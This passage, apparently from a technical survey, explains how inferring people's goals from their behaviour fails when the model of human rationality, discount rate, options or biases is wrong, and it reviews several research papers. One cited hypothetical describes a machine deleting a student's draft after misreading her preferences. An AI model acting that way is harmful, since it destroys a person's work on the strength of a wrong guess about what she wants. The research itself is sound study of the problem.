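- Potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the ranking alone, so each reward function has many equivalent versions. Pick the version with the smallest numbers overall.
- Rescale both results to the same length, which removes any difference in units.
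- Take half the straight-line distance between them.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer that is wrong by 0.5 has done little better than guess. As the distance increases, so does the largest share of what is at stake that a person could lose if a machine pursued the wrong reward function.

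### What the standard models tolerate

An observer that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Such an observer has to treat everything a person does as a best choice. If a man who prefers the lift absent-mindedly takes the stairs one day in a hundred, the observer must conclude that he likes both equally.

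Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving because it treats the most frequent action as the best one and allows the others to occur sometimes. Suppose soup is worth 10 to a woman, salad 8 and liver 1, and she has soup 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. These frequencies don't fit the Boltzmann formula, but the observer will still correctly infer that soup is her favourite. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for any pattern of mistakes, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But the observer will also wrongly conclude that she likes salad and liver equally, so it will have no reason to order salad rather than liver when the soup runs out.

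The reliability parameter, β, is the only thing the observer can be wrong about and still be sure of getting the whole order right. A wrong β stretches or shrinks all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which doesn't affect their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the person's shortfall from what the observer's model treats as ideal behaviour grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so halving the error in β from 20% to 10% cuts the limit on the shortfall to a quarter. β mattered far more in the earlier example with goals A and B, because the observer had seen only one step and had to choose between two fixed candidates. Here it knows the whole policy and can rescale the rewards to fit.

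Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good inference when the observed policy is slightly off. The man who gets 0.001 from coffee chooses it about 50.02% of the time if β is 1, so a tiny bias towards tea would reverse the preference the observer infers, giving a STARC distance of 1. This mistake does little harm, since a man who hardly cares which drink he gets loses hardly anything from it. But ruling out reward functions with very small numbers doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a weak preference without changing it.

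### A wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of the world

All the standard models fail if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, and estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. Suppose the woman who walks through the park to the bakery has a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her behaviour adds 900 for entering the park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At 0.9 these cancel out, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. At 0.89 the penalty counts for only 890, so the trip seems to be worth 10 more than it is. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, the error would be 10,000.

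An assistant that used a discount factor of 0.9 both to infer her rewards and to plan for her in the same park would still pick her favourite option, because the two errors would cancel. It could go badly wrong if somebody then corrected the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the difference between the true and assumed discount factors, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

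The same is true if the observer is wrong about the effects of the agent's actions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for an attempt to move right, so the agent behaves identically under both. An observer that thinks the ground is dry will conclude that the agent likes going right. But if the second reward function is the true one, the agent would go left on dry ground.

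### When a small bias does great harm, and when it can't

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure errors differently. They describe the reward by one or more unknown parameters and define the error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. For the error in the behavioural model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are identical.

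Their first result applies to tasks where actions vary continuously, such as turning a dial. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there could be a biased person whose behaviour stays within that limit but who still misleads the observer so much that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a dial runs from 0 to 1, and a parameter between 0 and 1 determines whether a person prefers low or high settings. This person prefers low settings, but a bias makes her a billion times more drawn than she should be to a tiny band of settings around 1. She almost never lands in the band because it is so narrow, and her overall behaviour is very close to what the observer expects. But if the only setting in the data is exactly 1, the observer concludes that she likes high settings, which is as wrong as possible. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely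 in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data.

Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the true and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave*. In words, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

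average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the parameters change. If c is 2, a divergence of 0.01 allows an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 0.1. To halve the limit on the typical error, researchers would have to cut the divergence to a quarter. If behaviour barely depends on the reward, c is close to zero and the guarantee is weak. For example, if c is 0.002, the same divergence allows an average squared error of up to 10.

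Ordinary planning can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, for whom going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, so it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer that sees the agent go up can't tell whether θ is low or high.

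### Tests in grids and a moon-landing game

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small errors stay small with more natural biases. They built three grids of 8 × 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava worth nothing. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, so they risked the dangerous route to the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping place. In all three grids, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

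The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position, a number between 0 and 1, from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

To get real human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before the lander had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect player to this imitation, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. Some improvement was expected because the series ends with the correct model, but a slightly wrong model never led to a terrible inference along the way.

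The experiments are more reassuring than the formulas. Hong and colleagues prove that, for short-sighted people, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be huge. With the grid's five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, which is not a useful bound for a value known to lie between 1 and 4. The experiments are limited too, because the observer had only one number to infer in every test.

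### Where the two camps disagree

The bakery example shows how both sides can be right about the same mistake. Suppose the observer knows that toast is worth 6 to the woman and the walk nothing, and has to infer only the value of the bread. At her real discount factor of 0.89, bread worth 10 makes the trip worth 8.9. If the observer knows β, it can work out the trip's value from how often she chooses it over toast. Assuming a discount factor of 0.9, the observer concludes that the bread is worth 8.9 / 0.9, or about 9.9, an error of 1%. But if it considers every possible reward for every step of the trip, the error can be arbitrarily large.

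The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which of these cases is more like learning what people want. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the behaviour best, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Strong log-concavity also rules out ambiguity, because it allows only one best fit, and two reward functions that produced the same behaviour would fit it equally well. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases several reward functions fit, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can have similar parameters but opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist.

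Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function the observer considers, so a single contrived counterexample is enough to break it. They acknowledge that some of their negative results may disappear if the observer considers fewer reward functions. For example, if only one step in the environment carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A sensible prior would help in a similar way.

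The answer depends on whether the observer can consider only a small set of reward functions that still includes the true one. This is a reasonable assumption when the observer is inferring the position of a landing pad, and Hong and colleagues' optimism seems justified for tasks like that. It is much less reasonable when the observer is inferring what a person wants in general, because a short list of parameters would probably leave out something the person cares about. A long list would bring back the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results depend on.

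### A bias can reveal more than perfect behaviour

An observer may also be wrong about what kind of mistakes people make. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this by simulating eight departures from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked inferences about real people.

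One of the paper's environments is a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so watching it doesn't reveal which. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. An observer that knows the agent is short-sighted can therefore work out the smaller reward's value.

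An agent that plans at most four steps ahead may head for the smaller of two rewards because the larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer that doesn't know about this limit and assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to the agent as the distant one, or more.

Chan and colleagues found the same advantage in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, an observer with the correct model typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%. This fell to 44% for a driver who planned five steps ahead and to 25%, no better than a guess, for one who planned seven. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, while the driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever its reward function.

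In 20 randomly generated environments, given enough data, seven of the eight biases were more informative at some strength than perfect rationality was. Many other strengths were less informative.

Using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. This is consistent with the work of Hong and colleagues, who studied what happens as the model gets close to the truth. Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model is often good enough. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

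Sometimes the observer can't make up for a wrong model by choosing a different reward function. The 2025 paper *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* used 100 simulated drives by a driver with limited attention. It assumed that the driver noticed everything and fitted rewards, β, a rate of random errors and a discount factor, but the fitted model still did not capture the driver's behaviour.

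### Mistaking which options a person had

A shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger, duller one. An observer that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives this example in its study of observers that are wrong about a person's options but right about how people choose among them.

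The worst errors occur when the observer imagines good options that the person didn't have and overlooks bad ones that they did have. Suppose a wheelchair user takes the shorter of two long ramps. An observer that overlooks the longer ramp, and thinks the person could have taken the stairs, will believe they chose the longest route available. It will infer that they like long routes, which is the opposite of the truth. If it had known about the longer ramp, it would have had some evidence that they were trying to avoid a long route.

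Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. When the observer knew all the person's real options but also imagined one better than any of them, the average loss was 0.23. When it also overlooked some of the real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The median loss was zero in both cases, so most errors did no harm and a few did a great deal. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers include too many options rather than too few.

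Some errors cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the observer is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first, the expected loss is zero.

The person may also have known something that the record leaves out. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor's decision that can look like a mistake in the data, although it was close to the best one given what the doctor could see. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

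### People who act in order to teach

People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot working out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot will use the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both will use the pavement.

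Suppose the robot starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it takes the behaviour literally, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that assumes teaching learns more from real teachers, but it draws far too strong a conclusion from people who are just walking.

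Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is safer in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, in the sense that mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. By their definition, a teacher is at least as helpful to a literal robot as a literal person is. A robot that expects teaching can't do better with a literal person than a literal robot does, because the literal robot already responds optimally to that person.

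They checked this with data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. The literal robot was more accurate with the first group and slightly more accurate even with the second, though the difference in the second group was not statistically significant.

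One reason is that people don't teach consistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of those playing for themselves, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also differ from the teaching model in other ways.

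Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. The example has two possible goals and three actions. One action occurs only with the first goal, another only with the second, and the third with both. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as a second model does, but it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. It predicts better because it is more accurate about how often people with the second goal take the action that occurs only with that goal. That action already identifies their goal, so the extra accuracy doesn't help. To infer goals well, a model has to be accurate about how much more likely the ambiguous action is under one goal than under the other.

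## Can human limits and mistakes be built into the model?

A wrong model of human behaviour can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal, so researchers have tried to make their models more like real people. Some write in particular biases by hand. Others learn people's mistakes from data, assume only that people improve with practice, or simulate a person who can plan only a little way ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these methods, so each still needs normative assumptions.

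### A doughnut on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds two human failings, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, to inverse planning. Hyperbolic discounting explains why someone might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because a day's delay always reduces value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures impatience, so the first day of waiting reduces the value by a much larger proportion than the thirty-first.

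In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but just before she gets there, she turns off and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop is closer to where she started. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone to that branch, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking.

Suppose k is 1 and we measure delays in minutes. A doughnut is worth 4 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 10. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 minutes from her starting point, the one on her route is 4, and the café is 6.

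| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 / 4 = 1 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 | 10 / 7 = 1.43 |
| At the door of the second shop | too far back | 4 / 1 = 4 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 |

Alice sets out intending to reach the café, but at the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth more to her. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has the same preferences, is *sophisticated*. She knows she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes a 7-minute route that avoids the shop. When she sets out, the café is worth 10 / 8 = 1.25 to her by that route, still more than the nearer doughnut shop.

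An observer can run this calculation backwards. If it knows that a doughnut is worth 4 to Alice and that k is 1, it can infer from her route that the café is worth between 7 and 12. If the café were worth less than 7, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have resisted the second shop.

Evans and colleagues' program isn't given any of these numbers. It uses Bayes' rule to infer the walker's preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together, along with whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. It infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive, and that if she is naive, she likes the café more than doughnuts, but not by too much. If the program also isn't given what the walker knows, more explanations fit. For example, Beth's longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed, so she may have hoped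 to eat there.

Alice and Beth are invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who were not told this, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also gave those explanations more weight.

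A third experiment showed 50 people a walker who ate at the doughnut shop on two trips and reached the café on one, by Beth's route. Of the 50, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A version of the program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The match between 54% and 59% is weaker than it looks, because the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The share of people who hold an opinion also differs from one observer's confidence in it. Still, about half of the people rejected the simple rule that someone likes best whatever they choose most often.

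The program's normative assumption is that a walker's real preference is what they want before discounting, which is why the café counts as Alice's goal and the doughnut as a lapse.

The method also depends on including the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep working on it and still finishes late. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing all night. According to the paper, a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

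### People who plan a little at a time

Many different mistakes happen because planning is hard. *Bounded rationality* means acting sensibly within limits of time, memory, knowledge and computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models these limits directly, so that the mistakes follow from them.

One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors, and keys that each work only once. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its key on the first door in the way, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. It can now never reach the gem, although anyone watching can see that it was trying to. Under the Boltzmann formula based on remaining cost, a step that puts a goal out of reach has infinite cost and therefore zero probability. An observer using this formula would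 rule out the blue gem just when a person would become sure that it was the agent's goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' simulated agent works in three steps:

- It draws a random limit on how many situations it will examine. Moderate limits are the most common.
- It searches for a way to the goal, mostly following promising options, until it succeeds or reaches the limit. It then keeps the plan that leads to the last situation it examined.
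- It carries out this partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

If the search stops before the agent has discovered the second door, using the key straight away looks like a good idea.

The observer runs many of these simulated agents at once, some for each possible goal. After every step the real agent takes, the observer gives more weight to the simulated agents that did the same and less to the others. From time to time it can drop those that fit badly and copy those that fit well. It can also give a few of them a new goal or a revised plan, so it can reconsider a goal it dismissed too early. The probability of a goal is the share of total weight held by the simulated agents pursuing it.

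Suppose there are ten simulated agents for each gem, and the real agent walks past the door to the red gem. Nine of the ten agents seeking the red gem would have opened that door, so they lose nearly all their weight. The real agent then unlocks the first door towards the blue gem. The four blue agents with the lowest planning limits also unlock it, while the six better planners look for more keys. One yellow agent and no red ones unlock it too. Four of the five agents that still match the real agent's actions are seeking the blue gem, so the probability that the real agent wants the blue gem is 80%. The failed plan is evidence for this goal because a poor planner with the same goal would have failed in the same way.

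The method also saves computation. A standard observer works out in advance how to reach every possible goal from every situation, but this one extends a simulated agent's plan only when that plan runs out or no longer fits. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path, and the average computing time per step. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer that received the whole path in advance, which would be impossible in live use, so that it could focus its calculations.

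| Task and number of goals | Limited planners | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems, 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer won easily in the taxi task, which has only 125 states. In the keys-and-gems maze and the server task, it did no better than guessing, because it ran out of computation before it had worked out how good each situation was. The Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge was more accurate than the limited planners in every task by this stage. Much of the new method's advantage therefore comes from being practical in large problems. It can also recognise a goal sooner. A quarter of the way through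 the keys-and-gems paths, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the observer with advance knowledge. The paths favoured the method, because the imperfect ones came from the same kind of simulated agent that the method assumes.

The new method's inferences also resembled people's judgements. Eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten paths in the maze, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer that knew the path. In one film, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People then changed their guess to the blue gem, and the new method's inference changed in the same way. The Boltzmann observer still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because its formula gives a fairly high probability to undoing an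 earlier step by accident.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version of the method. This version still limits the planning at each step, but the agent keeps improving a whole policy and chooses its actions using the Boltzmann formula.

#### How far ahead, and looking at what?

Some people plan further ahead than others, and most people find some problems harder than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more searching, and the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann formula can't explain the switch because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard it was to find. An assistant that understood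 that the route was hard to find could give the agent a hint at the first turning instead of helping it reach the blue star.

Jacob and colleagues treat how much an agent searches as an unknown and infer it together with the agent's rewards. This takes little extra computation if the agent's search method improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. Simulating a search 20 steps deep also produces the result of every shallower search, so an observer can compare all 20 limits with about as much computation as the deepest one requires. In simulated mazes with five exits, this approach predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' search limits almost perfectly. However, the agents were programmed to behave exactly as this approach assumes.

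Human attention is limited too. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. The driver tends to notice what matters for the plan, but habit can make it miss things. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would spot. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch and steers round the next, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and may slide into a parked car. Rawat and Rust describe a similar idea called *rational inattention*, in which obtaining information uses resources.

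When the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover their habits, they found harmless habits easier to detect than dangerous ones. Ignoring a parked car could end the journey, so even drivers prone to this usually notice the car, and the habit rarely shows. The method also solves only half of the problem, because it infers the driver's habits but takes the driver's goal as given.

### Learning the mistakes from data

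Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. They trained a neural network as a planner that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. To infer someone's rewards, the method first adjusts the network until it behaves like that person, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces what the person did.

Because of the impossibility theorem, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then try two additions. In the first, the observer is given the person's rewards in some of the tasks and learns from those how the person plans. In the second, it is given no rewards but assumes that the person is nearly rational, so it starts with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and adjusts it.

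They tested both on simulated people in grids of 14 × 14 squares. There were six kinds of people: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random errors. An observer's score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the rewards the observer had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over the six kinds.

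| Observer | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning, assumes no mistakes | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes no mistakes | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |

In the first column, learning the biases gained nothing over assuming that there were none, and exact planning beat every network. The networks did worse because they can only approximate planning. For the perfect planner, exact planning scored 98%, but the network that had learned from known rewards scored only 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The second column is more favorable to learning, though part of the exact planner's sharp drop there comes from its assumption that people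 make no random errors.

The second approach depends heavily on initial training on a perfect planner. When Shah and colleagues left out that training, the score fell to about 3%. Yet this version was better at predicting behaviour in new grids, getting 72% of the perfect planner's moves right, compared with 64% for the version with the training. The combination of rewards and planner it had learned explained the behaviour very well but could not be used to help anyone.

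#### Going straight from behaviour to reward

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict reward functions directly from behaviour, without a planner. Each training example pairs behaviour with the reward function behind it. The method needs no theory of how people choose. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of person, which suggests that learning to imitate planning was indeed what limited the earlier method.

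They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the real rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method also worked with an arm that always reached for the wrong place, provided that its error followed a rule the network could learn to reverse.

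This avoids the impossibility theorem because the training data include the correct rewards. The simulator sets every task's reward function, so Schwarzer and colleagues could look up the reward in any situation. In most of their experiments they used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations by a scripted arm and 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward. Nobody can look up what a real person wanted, so somebody would have to supply the labels, for example by asking people or judging from their faces. Any normative assumptions would enter at that step. Schwarzer and colleagues call learning from estimated rewards an important open problem.

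With enough data and a capable enough network, the method provably makes the best inference that the behaviour allows. This guarantee holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so a system trained on people cooking would have no guarantee for people cooking while ill. The method also needs a lot of data for harder tasks. With poor demonstrations, cutting the number of pick-up tasks from 1,280 to 80 reduced the distance closed from 78% to 50%. When the labelled situations didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to the wrong places, and the robot went there.

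#### Habits

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presents a way to adapt to one person's mistakes without collecting human data first. It starts from a weakness in the Boltzmann model. Suppose a woman has three routes to work and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. Even if the observer knows she is going to work, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

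Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but the woman keeps to a single policy. Each of her actions is therefore evidence about which policy she has, and the observer soon expects her to take the longer route. There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate a varied sample of good ones.

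Habits also change what an observer should conclude about goals. Suppose the observer thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer the scenic route or the fast one, and that each choice she makes has an 80% chance of matching her preference. If she chooses afresh every day, the odds that she prefers the scenic route are 256 to 1 after four scenic mornings. If she chose once and has stuck to it since, the odds are only 4 to 1, and a year of scenic mornings would not change them. An observer that treated her habit as a series of separate choices would therefore be far too confident. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this to later work.

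### Someone who is still finding out what they like

All the methods so far assume that how a person chooses stays the same, but someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is about what an observer can infer while the viewer is still learning.

The weaker of its two assumptions is that the viewer has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. The assumption doesn't specify how the viewer learns or which mistakes they make along the way.

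An observer can then do well by simply assuming that the viewer's last choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the viewer's. For example, if the viewer's regret after 10,000 films is 100, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per film. If the viewer faces different situations, such as watching alone or with children, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the limit rises by 1 for each situation.

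The observer can't in general learn more than the best choice in each situation. The paper proves this with a viewer who picks a thriller every time. This viewer has no regret if they enjoy only thrillers, and also none if they enjoy every genre equally. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so any estimate it makes of what the viewer enjoys must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long it watches. If the service loses its thrillers, the observer can't tell whether to offer a comedy.

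The stronger assumption is that the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a known β, and that their estimates of how much they like each option approach the truth. The observer can then work out the rewards, up to a constant, from the logarithm of how often the viewer has chosen each option. If the viewer's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average error after 10,000 choices is roughly a tenth of the average after 100. The limit on the observer's error is looser when the viewer rarely picks some of the options. In tasks where one choice affects the next, the observer learns the value of each action including its consequences, so it still can't tell whether the woman in the earlier example likes the park or the bakery.

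The stronger assumption helps because a Boltzmann-rational viewer keeps making informative mistakes, even after years of practice. A viewer who masters the choice stops providing this information. The most useful time to watch someone may therefore be early on, while they are still trying things out, but the no-regret assumption alone isn't enough to interpret what they do then.

### How much of this has worked on real people?

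Most of the evidence comes from simulated agents. Evans and colleagues used real people as judges but invented the walkers. The study of drivers' attention used real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo but simulated the drivers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has proofs but no experiments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried their method on five people, who each produced 30 paths. After seeing three quarters of a path, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the keys-and-gems maze (33% by guessing) and 73% of the time in the word-spelling task (20% by guessing). This is encouraging because the method was not given any information about how these people planned, but it was a pilot study with few possible goals.

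Jacob and colleagues used much larger records, from 948 games in which one player described one of three colours and another had to pick it out. Speakers sometimes consider how the listener will interpret a description, so they may call a purple patch "blue" if another purple patch is beside it. The model treated the depth of this reasoning as the hidden limit, and inferred the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a model that took every description literally. Modelling the limits made almost no difference to the accuracy of the inferred goals, but the inferred limits made sense. The least successful pairs appeared to use only literal descriptions, while better ones sometimes thought about the listener.

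In human chess games, the same approach predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method and 42.1% for a program that imitated players without searching ahead. The inferred amount of search was greater for stronger players and in games with more time to think. But Jacob and colleagues assumed the players were trying to win, so they measured how people pursue a known goal.

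Laidlaw and Dragan found a much bigger difference in Overcooked, a video game where two players make and deliver soup together. In recordings of real players, the Boltzmann model predicted the next action no better than chance, even though it was given the goal. People kept making the same inefficient move in the same place, and the model kept predicting that they would stop. The new model predicted their actions almost as well as a program trained on recordings of other people playing, and needed less than three minutes of data from each player. It also made a better teammate than the Boltzmann model, though the partner in that test was a program that imitated human play.

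Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when it knows the goal, it can't infer the right goal from that behaviour. This is too strong as a general rule, as the earlier example of the woman ordering soup shows. But consistent mistakes are a serious problem, because the action people take most often is then the wrong one.

The case for replacing the Boltzmann model is therefore better supported than any particular replacement. When researchers inferred an unknown goal from real behaviour, people were choosing among three colours, three gems or five words. The chess and Overcooked studies involved more complex tasks, but the observer knew the goal. None of these studies tested whether a better model of human mistakes helps a machine work out what someone wants in everyday life. Such a test would need a trustworthy record of what people really wanted, which supervised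 reward inference would also need for training.

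## In what form should a machine represent a goal?

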